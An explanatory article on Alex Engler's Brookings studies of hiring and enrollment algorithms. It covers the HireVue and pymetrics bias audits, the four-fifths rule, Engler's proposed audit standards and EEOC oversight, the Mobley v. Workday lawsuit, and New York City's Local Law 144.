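# Alex Engler's Brookings studies of algorithms in hiring and college enrollment

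## Engler's hiring research and two early audits of hiring software

Alex Engler is a data scientist who studied AI policy as a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, D.C. In 2021 he published two studies of algorithms there. *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* is about hiring algorithms, which use data about job candidates to score, rank or select them. *Enrollment algorithms are contributing to the crises of higher education* is about the software colleges use to decide how much scholarship money to offer each admitted applicant. The hiring paper came first, and Brookings (2021) introduced it as recent at an event on 14 April. The enrollment study was out by 14 September, and Engler (2021) wrote about it under the same title for the website Tech Policy Press.

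Before Brookings, Engler ran a master's program in computational analysis and public policy at the University of Chicago, according to *Alex C. Engler*, his biography on the website of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. He later worked on technology and democracy at the US National Security Council. In May 2025 he became executive director of a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, according to the university's *Introducing the Penn Center on Media, Technology, and Democracy*.

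The hiring paper discloses that Microsoft supports Brookings' Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative and that Amazon gives Brookings general, unrestricted support. Brookings states that no donation influenced the findings. Both donors have a stake in the subject. Microsoft owns LinkedIn, one of the job platforms whose data Engler wanted independent researchers to see, and Amazon once built a résumé-screening tool that turned out to be biased against women. Engler discusses the Amazon tool critically, so there is no obvious sign of favor.

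### How a hiring algorithm learns, and what it learns

Hiring algorithms often use supervised machine learning. A developer collects records of people whose results are known, such as employees with performance ratings, and fits a model that links their traits to those results. The model then scores new candidates by how closely they resemble the people who did well.

The startup pymetrics, which screens candidates with online games, is a fairly clear example. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, a March 2021 conference paper by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, describes its process. An employer identifies its strong performers in a role, typically 50 to 100 people, and they play twelve games that measure how they think and behave. Pymetrics then trains a model to distinguish these employees from a comparison group drawn from its database. Applicants play the same games, and the software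 sorts them into three tiers. In the usual setup, it does not recommend anyone who scores below the 50th percentile.

A hiring model's results depend on who counts as a strong performer. Engler gives the example of a sales job, where total sales may depend more on the quality of the leads a manager assigns than on skill. If managers give the best leads to salespeople they favor, a model's sales predictions will reflect that favoritism as well as skill. Performance reviews and salaries have the same problem. Making the model more accurate doesn't help, because the measure it predicts is flawed.

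Engler also cited research showing that speech recognition works worse for African American speakers, and that language models can be biased against women and people with disabilities. Small biases can add up because an applicant may pass through several algorithms in a row, from the one that decides who sees the job advertisement to the one that scores the interview.

Engler still did not oppose the software, because the people it replaces are biased too. He cited an experiment with otherwise identical résumés under white-sounding and African American-sounding names, and a 2017 meta-analysis of 28 studies that found no change in hiring discrimination against African Americans over 25 years. Psychologists have found implicit bias hard to reduce. Cognitive ability tests, which employers have used for decades, can produce large racial gaps. Engler accepted the conclusion of a 2019 paper, *Discrimination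 in the Age of Algorithms*, that algorithms can be more transparent than human decision-makers and could therefore help combat discrimination.

That is a claim about potential, and Engler conceded that nobody had systematically studied the effects of hiring algorithms in use, because the systems are proprietary. An earlier survey of 18 vendors' public statements, which its authors summarized in Brookings' *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring*, had found that the industry rarely discloses details of its methods. Engler also doubted that competition would fix this, because careful fairness work costs money and buyers can't tell careful vendors from careless ones when all of them advertise unbiased models. An algorithmic audit, in which an outside party examines the system, is one way to check their claims.

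### The four-fifths rule

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers two forms of hiring discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a practice that appears neutral but disadvantages a protected group. A hiring algorithm that is not given a candidate's sex can still have a disparate impact if the traits it scores highly are more common among men.

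Adverse impact is usually measured by comparing selection rates. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom a tool or employer moves forward, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest one. Under the four-fifths rule, an impact ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.40/0.50 = 0.8, exactly at the threshold. If the tool advanced only 39 women, their ratio would be 0.78, which is below it.

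The ratio does not depend on sample size. With 100 applicants in each group, a ten-point gap could easily be due to chance (a standard z-test gives a p-value of about 0.16). With 1,000 in each group and the same rates, the ratio is still 0.8, but chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. TechTarget's *Why algorithmic auditing can't fully cope with AI bias in hiring* incorrectly gives the year as 1991. The rule is a rough guide, not the legal test. Engler told TechTarget that a tool that satisfies it has passed a "bare-minimum check". Frida Polli, then chief executive of pymetrics, pointed out that employers may fall below the rule's threshold if they can show that the practice is job-related and predictive.

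The guidelines may be rescinded. The Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that their framework is inconsistent with Title VII, the law firm NT Lakis reported. In October the EEOC's proposal to rescind the guidelines was under White House review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

### ORCAA's audit of HireVue

HireVue sells software that records candidates answering set interview questions and can score the recordings. A privacy nonprofit complained about the company to the Federal Trade Commission in 2019, according to the Fortune article *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (Kahn, 2021). In spring 2020, HireVue hired O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), mathematician Cathy O'Neil's consultancy.

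ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers only one use case, ready-made assessments for early-career candidates, including students on campus. The software used video answers and games to score each candidate on eight competencies, such as communication and adaptability. The top-ranked candidates went on to an interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a human reviewed the rest.

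ORCAA began by reading HireVue's documentation. It then asked HireVue's staff, a client, groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates, and a fairness researcher how the tool could fail them. It mapped their concerns onto a grid, worked with HireVue to rank them, and listed remedies for the company to carry out.

The most concrete finding was that HireVue's software referred videos for human scoring at different rates by ethnicity. It referred about 5% of videos overall because they had too little content, and the rates differed largely because minority candidates more often gave answers like "I don't know". HireVue began scoring those answers by algorithm, which closed the gap in referrals. ORCAA did not report whether the candidates did better under the algorithm than under human reviewers.

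ORCAA described HireVue's own tests for bias. The company computes the impact ratio between the groups with the lowest and highest pass rates, runs a z-test at the 5% level, and won't release an assessment that shows adverse impact on both measures. ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". But Engler objected that ORCAA neither analyzed HireVue's data independently nor evaluated its models directly, and The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* reported that the evaluation left out the training data and the code. On accuracy, ORCAA reported that the models predict the scores that trained human reviewers or the psychometric tests would have given. Predicting those scores is different from predicting who will do the job well, and any bias in the reviewers' scores can pass into the model.

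ORCAA acknowledged that this was not a comprehensive audit, that it had not covered the custom assessments that predict outcomes such as sales, and that it had relied on HireVue's statements about which remedies were in place. It also wrote that the use case was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business.

HireVue (2021) announced the results on 12 January and called the same case "a representative use case", which contradicts ORCAA's report. It also changed the start of the quoted sentence from "The assessments", meaning the ready-made ones ORCAA had looked at, to "[HireVue] assessments", which reads as though it covers the whole product line. The release did name the early-career assessment, and HireVue later defended itself on that ground. Its chief executive, Kevin Parker, disputed that the company had mischaracterized anything, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm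 auditing startups need to succeed*.

Engler (2021) was the first to make the charge of misrepresentation, in *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable*, a January article for Fast Company. He noted that HireVue had dropped facial analysis only from new assessments and would keep it in older ones until their next review, which ORCAA's report confirms. He also complained that he could not quote the report, because HireVue let him download it only after he agreed not to share it. Lindsey Zuloaga, HireVue's chief data scientist, answered in TechTarget that anyone interested could read the report, and that the company wanted to protect its intellectual property and keep the report from being quoted haphazardly. HireVue denied that the terms were a true nondisclosure agreement, though they had much the same effect on a critic who wanted to compare the report with the press release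 in print.

Engler's claim about who made the audit narrow has weaker support. He wrote that ORCAA had proposed more holistic examinations and had little leverage over HireVue, its client. Zuloaga told The Markup that HireVue had been open to any kind of audit and had not limited the auditors' access, and that ORCAA had asked for a single use case. Jake Appel, ORCAA's chief strategist, gave TechTarget a compatible account, saying that a narrow case can be explored exhaustively and that the way to address the narrowness is to audit other cases too. Both men had reasons to defend the work, but their accounts agree, and the audit report presents the choice of a "challenging" case as ORCAA's advice.

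### Northeastern's audit of pymetrics

Four computer scientists at Northeastern University audited pymetrics in the summer of 2020. They asked whether its process reliably produces models that satisfy the four-fifths rule, as the company claims. This was a much narrower question than ORCAA had asked.

Engler describes the audit as an examination of seven models with access to documentation, data and source code, but Wilson and colleagues had the training and test data for only one of them. They received a blank template and seven completed notebooks, the files in which pymetrics' data scientists build a model for a client. The company picked five of the seven at random from recent work. The auditors spent most of their effort on the notebook that came with data.

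The auditors read the code and found that it calculated the impact ratio correctly and did not use race or sex in training. Then, acting as a malicious client, they supplied manipulated employee data to see whether the software would let a biased model through. It corrected or flagged the model every time. However, nothing in the code stopped a data scientist from skipping the bias check and uploading a model anyway. To prevent this, pymetrics relied on a checklist of over 100 questions and a second reviewer, which the auditors judged reasonable.

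The auditors' most thorough test concerned missing data. When a player skips part of a game, pymetrics replaces the missing value with the median for all players. The auditors found that missing values were more common in some demographic groups than in others, and that the groups often played differently, so using one median for everyone could distort the bias check. They repeated the check with other ways of replacing missing values, and the model still passed at the cutoffs pymetrics uses.

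The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed, but the audit had limits, some of which they had agreed to in advance. They would not question the choice of the four-fifths rule or test combined groups such as Black women. They also did not examine whether the games measure anything relevant to a job. They could not directly verify that the people in pymetrics' test data resemble real applicants, and they assumed the company had supplied its code and data in good faith.

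pymetrics paid for the work, as a grant to the university that arrived in full before the auditors delivered their findings. The auditors put the contract and the budget online and kept the right to publish unfavorable results, after giving the company 30 days to fix any problem. Code, data and internal manuals stayed confidential. Engler noted that the audit disclosed no specific bias statistics for finished models, though the paper does chart the ratio for the one model whose data the team held.

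Four of the paper's eight authors, including Polli, worked for pymetrics. According to a footnote, the company contributed to the background, design and discussion but did not materially write or alter the audit's methods or results. Mona Sloane, a researcher at New York University, objected to the cooperative approach more broadly. She argued that it only checks whether a tool works as intended and leaves out questions such as the diversity of its developers, and that vendors can interfere with auditors who depend on them for money. Polli replied that cooperation was needed only for access to the code and that the auditors had full publishing rights. This answers the concern about interference fairly well but doesn't address Sloane's point about scope, which the auditors' own list of exclusions supports.

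Polli called the two audits "night and day" and told TechTarget that Northeastern had examined the entire pymetrics platform, but according to the paper, the team audited only the game-based screening product. HireVue's Parker played down the value of seeing code, since most of the computation runs on widely available third-party technology. He has a point, and Polli herself compared bias testing to emissions testing, where the inspector measures the exhaust and can ignore the engine. But ORCAA did no data analysis in its HireVue audit, which would have been the equivalent of measuring the exhaust. That omission is the stronger complaint about the audit, and Parker's reply doesn't address it.

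### What two audits can show about incentives

Both companies paid their auditors, but Engler thought it relevant that academics with other income did a more thorough audit than a firm that depends on such contracts.

With only two cases, almost any other difference between them could explain the result. ORCAA's standard method is to interview stakeholders, and this revealed problems that Northeastern's questions would have missed, such as candidates abandoning the assessment partway. Wilson and colleagues credit much of their success to the fact that pymetrics had already documented a precise claim that an outsider could test. Academics also have interests. The Northeastern team, for example, hoped its paper would persuade more companies to give outsiders access.

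Better support for Engler's worry comes from outside the comparison. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) cites precedents from other fields, such as the checking of companies' sustainability reports, in which auditors were compromised because the audited company selected and paid them. O'Neil told The Markup that she most often loses work because lawyers fear an audit will find a problem the company can't fix, and the company will no longer be able to plead ignorance. If that is typical, companies that expect to pass are overrepresented among those that get audited. Engler added in Fast Company that Amazon had found the bias in its résumé tool and scrapped the project on its own, but that the public mostly remembers the sexist algorithm.

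In 2020, one vendor could open its code and data to outsiders, another could have its documents reviewed and its stakeholders interviewed, and both could tell customers that they had passed an independent audit. HireVue's Parker also wanted that to change, and told TechTarget that legislators or industry bodies should define what an audit is and what its report must contain.

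## The audit standard and federal oversight that Engler proposed

Engler wanted a standard for what an algorithmic audit must contain, and federal agencies that could enforce it. His argument in the Brookings hiring paper starts with the fact that auditing firms sell their services to the companies they examine. A firm may care about its reputation, but it also has to win contracts, and Engler expects its survival to depend on winning them.

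Financial auditors have the same conflict, since the companies they audit pay them too. Engler thinks market pressure, professional standards and government enforcement help keep financial auditors honest, but he found all three largely absent from algorithmic auditing.

### Three checks from financial auditing

Investors lose trust in an auditor whose clients report clean books until they go bankrupt. Engler's example is Ernst & Young, which missed an alleged $2 billion fraud at its client Wirecard. That loss of trust is a limited check, because Ernst & Young's reputation suffered only after the alleged fraud came out. Shareholders and honest executives also want a strict auditor because fraud costs them money. But a company won't fail because its hiring algorithm discriminates. The harm falls on individual applicants, who can rarely identify it.

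Professional standards limit a financial auditor's choices, but an algorithmic auditor and its client can decide between themselves how many models to examine, whether to look at any data, and how much to publish. Engler wrote that under clear standards, the HireVue review might count as a case study rather than an audit.

Engler mistakenly credited the Financial Accounting Standards Board with the Generally Accepted Auditing Standards. That board sets the accounting principles companies follow when they prepare their financial statements. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants issues the auditing standards, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board sets those for audits of public companies. Congress created the oversight board in 2002, after Enron's collapse, and took the job of setting those public-company standards away from the profession. If anything, this history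 helps Engler's case, because it suggests that professional norms needed government backing.

In finance, the government holds accountants liable if they knowingly or negligently enable a fraud, and those who departed from the standards have a harder time defending themselves. But an algorithmic auditor who clears a tool that a court later finds discriminatory shares no liability unless a contract requires it. Engler also thought such a ruling was unlikely, because a plaintiff would often need hiring data on many other candidates.

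Agencies can also check the auditors' work. Engler conceded that the oversight board had made little use of its powers, and he preferred the example of tax enforcement. If the Internal Revenue Service keeps fining one accountant's clients, other people will avoid that accountant. This works because the agency examines the returns itself, but no agency was examining hiring algorithms that way.

### What an audit would have to contain

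Engler's first group of criteria covers the auditing process. The auditor should control what it publishes, apart from narrow exceptions for proprietary information that both sides agree on in advance, and should have no other financial relationship with the company. The company should pay before it receives the results and should not learn the details of the investigation. The auditor should look for manipulated data, code or models rather than presume good faith.

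Engler would let auditors work from a sample of a vendor's models, because a vendor may build a separate model for each job at each client, which can mean hundreds or thousands a year. The sample could be random or drawn separately from each type of model or job. The auditor needs unrestricted access to some combination of data, code and trained model for each model in the sample. Engler thinks data and code are usually enough, because the auditor can use them to retrain the model, though examining the deployed version would be more thorough.

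The second group concerns documentation and what the model was built from. An auditor should find out whom the company dropped from its data, how it treated extreme values, and how it filled in missing ones. The training data should include enough successful hires from each group and a diverse set of applicants. If the vendor uses another company's speech transcription or language model, the auditor should trace how its errors affect the scores. The auditor should also check the vendor's claims in its advertising and in its instructions to employers for reading a score.

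In the third group, the model review, the auditor examines how the system ranks new applicants and reports the actual selection rates, not just whether they pass a legal threshold. The auditor runs the model on historical data, compares its scores with who was hired, and checks the inputs for protected characteristics and proxies for them. Engler would extend the analysis beyond the groups the law requires to combinations of race and sex and to finer categories, such as separating Middle Eastern from white applicants. The auditor should also test the system with synthetic data, question whether it predicts a suitable outcome, and recommend how often to repeat the audit as the model changes.

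Even the Northeastern audit of pymetrics, which Engler preferred, would not meet this standard, because it accepted the company's data in good faith and left out combined groups. Engler called his list a starting point and wanted experts and companies to develop it, perhaps through a professional standards organization. He didn't say how many models are enough or how large a gap is too large, so two auditors could follow the list and still reach different conclusions.

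### What the criteria catch in a sales-hiring model

Suppose a company screens applicants for sales jobs with a model trained on its current employees' total sales. It receives 400 applications, 100 from each of four groups:

| Group | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White men | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Black men | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| White women | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Black women | 100 | 30 | 30% |

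The selection rate is 45% for men and 40% for women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.40/0.45, or about 0.89. The rates by race are also 45% and 40%, so the model passes separate four-fifths checks on sex and race. But Black women advance at 30% while the most selected groups advance at 50%, a ratio of 0.6. Engler's subgroup criterion would reveal this disparity. Sellers reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (2026) that Stanford University researchers have found that a real tool can pass an audit in the aggregate and still systematically screen out Black applicants.

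If the company then adjusted the model until all four groups advanced at 45%, every impact ratio would be 1, but the model might still select the wrong people. For example, managers might give men more leads. A man who closes 30 of 100 leads outsells a woman who closes 20 of 50, even though her closing rate is 40% and his is 30%. A model trained on total sales would treat him as the better example. An auditor who questioned the outcome variable might suggest using sales per lead instead.

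The auditor would also run the model on past employees. If the model gave a passing score to 45 of the 50 men who sold well but only 12 of the 20 women who did, it would pass 90% of the successful men and 60% of the successful women, a failure of what computer scientists call equal opportunity. Selection rates cannot reveal this gap because they don't include who did the job well. However, the test relies on the same sales records, and a woman whose poor leads held down her sales isn't among the 20, so the auditor still has to examine the outcome itself.

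Synthetic candidates help audits cover people who barely appear in the training data. *For some employment algorithms, disability discrimination by default*, which Engler wrote for Brookings in 2019, describes how this gap can hurt disabled applicants. If successful salespeople tend to speak at a certain pace or lean forward in interviews, software trained on their videos would give higher scores to candidates who do the same. A candidate whose disability affects speech or posture may be just as good with customers but miss those points. Their score would then move toward the middle, which is too low to get the job when most applicants are rejected.

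A fix would require examples of successful people with many different disabilities for every model. HireVue had more than 200 models at the time, and its chief psychologist said facial actions could make up 29% of a candidate's score. Engler described a plausible way the software could discriminate, but he had no data on how disabled candidates scored. In 2022 he said the article explained that such software is "definitionally discriminatory", which is a stronger claim than the article established.

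Engler proposed publishing the auditor's conclusions and specific bias statistics for the models tested, which would let buyers compare vendors. He would keep the audited company's data, code and models confidential, because releasing them would endanger privacy and put the company at an unfair disadvantage.

### Requests to the EEOC and the Labor Department

Engler asked the EEOC to work out what it would need to carry out such audits itself. It would first need data, so he wanted the agency to explore how far it could demand company records when someone files a discrimination charge. Ten senators had recently asked the EEOC about its power to investigate companies that build and use hiring algorithms.

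He also wanted the government to consider making companies store their data, code and models, since nobody can audit a version that the vendor has overwritten. The agencies might need more technical staff, and he welcomed the EEOC's advertisements for two data scientists. He asked the EEOC to make clear that its audits would cover more than differences in selection rates.

Engler also suggested that the Labor Department office that oversees federal contractors allow contracts only with hiring-algorithm companies that produced compelling evidence of unbiased outcomes. The office has had much less room to do this since January 2025, when President Trump's Executive Order 14173 revoked the 1965 order that was the basis for its work against race and sex discrimination.

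### Are trained models "definitionally predictive"?

Engler also wanted to change the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule. Under the guidelines, an employer can defend a tool that has an adverse impact by showing that it is valid, for example that its scores predict job performance. Engler, following the researchers Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas, objected that this allows discriminatory tools as long as they are predictive. He called the standard unreasonable for supervised machine learning because such systems are "definitionally predictive".

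Taken literally, that is wrong, because training fits a model to past data, which doesn't guarantee that it will predict anything new. With 50 employees and 200 measured traits, even a simple linear model can usually reproduce the employees' ratings exactly, even if somebody assigned them at random, in which case the model would be useless for new applicants. A model can also predict the wrong outcome accurately, as the one trained on total sales does.

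The agencies that wrote the guidelines anticipated some of this. They told employers to use performance measures that matter to the job and to consider whether those measures are biased. They also advised against methods that overstate validity by exploiting chance, and recommended large samples or cross-validation, which tests a model on data held back from its training.

But the defense may still be too easy to establish. The guidelines generally accept a relationship between scores and performance if it is statistically significant at the 5% level, and they set no minimum strength. In a study of 2,000 people, a correlation of 0.05 would qualify (p is about 0.025), although it explains only 0.25% of the variation in performance. A vendor with plenty of data can easily find such weak but significant correlations. The agencies did promise close review when a weak correlation from a large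 study accompanies a large adverse impact, but that leaves a lot to the reviewer's judgment.

Under Title VII, plaintiffs can overcome a validity defense by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer's needs and that the employer refuses to adopt it. When the employer uses an algorithm, finding that alternative will often require access to the data and the model, so Engler's request for access may matter more than his objection to the word "predictive".

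### Disability guidance and Engler's testimony

In May 2022 the EEOC issued guidance on hiring algorithms under the Americans with Disabilities Act. Engler praised it in Brookings' *The EEOC wants to make AI hiring fairer for people with disabilities*. The EEOC said a tool can violate the act by screening out one person who could do the job with reasonable accommodation, even if disabled applicants as a group advance at the same rate as everyone else. Its examples included software that marks applicants down for an employment gap when they were being treated for a disability, and a personality test that asks about optimism and so screens out qualified people with depression.

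An impact ratio cannot settle a claim of that kind. The EEOC also told employers that a vendor's description of its tool as "validated" does not protect them. In his article, Engler mistakenly treats selecting women at less than 80% of the men's rate as illegal discrimination, but the four-fifths rule is only a rule of thumb.

Engler repeated his requests as a witness at an EEOC hearing on 31 January 2023 (*Navigating Employment Discrimination in AI and Automated Systems*, 2023). In his written statement, *Testimony of Alex C. Engler*, he cited the 2021 hiring paper and the 2022 article. He now asked for specialist algorithmic auditors as well as data scientists, and for attention to software that sets wages, allocates tasks or recommends dismissals.

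Engler's most practical suggestion was that the EEOC acquire hiring tools and test them before bringing any case. The National Institute of Standards and Technology already tested facial recognition software and published the results. Such a program would avoid the payment problem, because the vendor would not be the tester's client.

### The 2023 proposal for agency powers

In August 2023 Engler extended the idea beyond hiring in *A comprehensive and distributed approach to AI regulation*, published by Brookings. He proposed a law giving federal agencies two powers over algorithms in the fields they already regulate. An agency could use administrative subpoenas to get data, code, models and documents from the algorithms' vendors as well as their users. It could also designate a type of software as a "critical algorithmic system" and write binding rules for it.

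To make the designation, an agency would have to show that the software can endanger access to health care, economic opportunity or essential services, and that it affects processes the agency already regulates. It would also have to show that the software affects enough people, and Engler suggested a threshold of perhaps 500,000, or 25% of a particular group, such as an occupation. The agency could then choose rules to fit the risk, including disclosure to applicants, a right to correct data, performance tests, a non-algorithmic alternative, and storage of models.

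Engler argued that a government agency that oversees employment understands hiring better than a new AI regulator would, and that the human and algorithmic parts of a decision are hard to separate. He also saw a gap in oversight, because the EEOC could not directly enforce discrimination law against a vendor for developing and selling a discriminatory tool.

Engler acknowledged that federal rulemaking is slow, averaging four years in 16 cases that the Government Accountability Office had studied, and that a new administration can interrupt it. Agencies would also still need money and staff. He thought it would be better to update each civil rights and consumer protection law, but doubted that this was politically possible. He suggested adding a few universal rights that individuals could enforce in court, which would have made the scheme less dependent on who runs the agencies.

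### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The change of administration in 2025 showed that dependence. On 23 April, President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. By then the EEOC had deleted its guidance on assessing hiring algorithms for adverse impact.

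The Justice Department asserted in a June 2026 opinion that the Uniform Guidelines "embrace an unconstitutional reading" of Title VII, FindLaw reported. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC projected in its agenda that it would take final action in November 2026 to rescind its part of the guidelines, effective January 2027. The EEOC said the rescission would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines.

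On 23 July, EEOC (2026) proposed to end employers' reports to the agency on the demographic make-up of their workforces. The commissioners had voted 2-1 for the proposal. The law firm Seyfarth stressed that the reports remain compulsory until a final rule. One commissioner defended the data as useful for disparate impact work, and the chair, Andrea Lucas, replied by citing the Justice Department's opinion. In October the EEOC also revoked its guidance on applicants' criminal records, according to Law360's *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance*.

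Engler had asked the EEOC to look at more metrics and to tighten the validity defense. Rescinding the guidelines would remove the defense as he described it, but also the four-fifths rule. The agency has also abandoned the kind of enforcement he wanted to improve. But Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and no agency can repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue.

### Mobley v. Workday

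One such private lawsuit is the main test of a vendor's liability. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He alleged that he had applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs through its platform. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. His complaint also alleges that Workday's screening tools integrate pymetrics.

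Workday replied that it only sells software and is not an employer. The EEOC, still under the Biden administration, filed a brief in April 2024 arguing that federal discrimination law could apply to Workday, according to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024).

On 12 July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the disparate impact claims in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024) proceed. The relevant statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and she reasoned that employers cannot escape liability by delegating traditional functions such as hiring. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday was such an agent. She rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency and dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination.

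If the agency theory holds, the gap Engler saw in 2023 is smaller than he thought, at least where a vendor's software screens applicants for an employer. But at this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Lin has not found that Workday discriminated. Engler also wanted auditors to be liable, which the case does not test.

The lawsuit has since expanded. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join the age claim as a group, and in July she included people screened by HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. In March 2026 she held that the federal age discrimination law covers job applicants, HR Dive reported. In June she refused to dismiss a claim that the software penalizes signs of disability such as employment gaps, an example the EEOC used in 2022. Workday denies wrongdoing and told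 Sellers that its technology evaluates only job qualifications.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to refuse nationwide classes for the other claims, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that employers turn on and configure its features and that their recruiters decide whom to reject, so a court could judge its role only job by job. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined.

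Workday adds that applicants report the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This complicates the plaintiffs' case, but it is weak evidence of fairness because the reports come from people who chose to join a lawsuit and don't include the selection rates of older and younger applicants for comparable jobs.

The records produced so far may not allow anyone in the case to calculate those rates. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data contained no ages, and that the expert declined to give an opinion on causation. Engler predicted a similar difficulty in 2021, and it shows that an audit needs demographic data as well as the model and its scores. Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the group, its members would have to pursue their age claims separately,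 and each would face the same problem of proof.

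## New York City's bias audit law measured against the proposal

In November 2021 the New York City Council passed Local Law 144, which forbids employers from using certain hiring and promotion software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first such mandate in the world. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), a city agency that mainly enforces consumer protection law, wrote the detailed rules and began enforcing them on 5 July 2023.

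Engler wrote his 2021 audit criteria for auditors and federal agencies, but they are specific enough to apply to a city law. By those criteria, Local Law 144 requires only a small part of an audit, though employers must publish more bias statistics than either HireVue or pymetrics did in 2020.

### Which tools the law covers

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers automated employment decision tools, or AEDTs. An AEDT is software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a simple output, such as a score or a recommendation, that is used to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in screening applicants or employees up for promotion.

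Whether an employer needs an audit depends largely on what "substantially assist" means. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits the phrase to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. An employer that gives a software score 40% of the weight and two other criteria 30% each therefore needs an audit, but an employer that gives the same score and the other two criteria equal weight doesn't.

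The law also covers only people who have applied for a specific job. Software that searches a résumé bank or invites people to apply is exempt, according to DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). Engler's concern about bias started earlier in the hiring process, with the algorithm that decides who sees the job advertisement.

### What the auditor calculates

If a tool selects applicants, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. A tool that only scores people has no selection rate, because each employer decides what score is high enough. For these tools the auditor uses a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the sample's median. The impact ratio is then the group's scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group.

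A ratio based on the median can hide a large gap among the top scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take a test and 50 of each score above the median, so the ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers and 16 of them are men, it selects 16% of the men and 4% of the women, a ratio of 0.25. In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues call the median an unrealistic cutoff because employers set their own.

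Local Law 144 does not set a minimum score that a tool must reach in its audit. In one example in DCWP's rule, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. The law would let the employer keep using that tool after publishing the figure. DCWP's guidance confirms that the law requires no particular action in response to audit results, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

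Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on its website, with the source of the data and each group's numbers, rates and ratios. It must also give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice, tell them which characteristics the tool assesses, and explain how to request an alternative process, though the rule doesn't require the employer to provide one. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unaudited use counts as a separate violation.

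### Where the law falls short of Engler's criteria

The law comes closest to the proposal's criteria in the groups it requires audits to cover. Because it requires ratios for combinations of race and sex, the employer in the earlier sales-hiring example would have to publish the 0.6 ratio for Black women. But the law uses the federal reporting categories, so it doesn't separate Middle Eastern from white applicants as Engler suggested, and it leaves out age and disability. Gerchick and colleagues cite an analysis of public comments that found industry lobbying had shaped this omission and the definition of an AEDT.

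The law also improved disclosure, because anyone can quote a published summary, whereas HireVue's download terms had prevented people from quoting its audit report. But employers publish the summaries, whereas Engler wanted auditors to control what they published. The city also has no central collection of audits, so readers have to search each employer's website.

The rule's definition of an independent auditor excludes anyone who helped build or use the tool, works for the employer or vendor, or has a financial interest in either. The definition still allows a vendor to choose and pay the auditor, and DCWP doesn't approve auditors. Unlike Engler's proposal, the rule doesn't require the client to pay before seeing the results or the auditor to look for manipulated data.

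The biggest gap is that the law gives auditors no right to access a tool's data, code or trained model. An auditor can do the required arithmetic with a list of applicants' sex, race and results. The law doesn't require anyone to ask whether total sales is a good measure of a salesperson, or how the tool scores someone whose disability affects their speech.

The law gives priority to data from the tool's actual use, which can reveal problems that a vendor's test sample would miss. If there isn't enough, the auditor may use test data, for which DCWP has set no requirements. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, even if those employers hire for different jobs.

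The law places all the duties on employers and employment agencies, so vendors are not responsible for having their own tools audited. Engler wanted auditors to be liable for bad audits, but neither the law nor the rule makes them liable. Applicants can still sue under other laws.

### Why researchers can't count violations

Wright and colleagues examined compliance five months after the law came into force. They had 155 students act as job seekers and check the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%). Gerchick and colleagues say the study found 13 audit reports rather than 18 because they count only distinct reports.

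If researchers can't find an employer's audit, the employer might have broken the law, but it also might not use such software, might have decided that its tool is not an AEDT, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have posted the audit somewhere hard to find. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance", so researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that violate the law.

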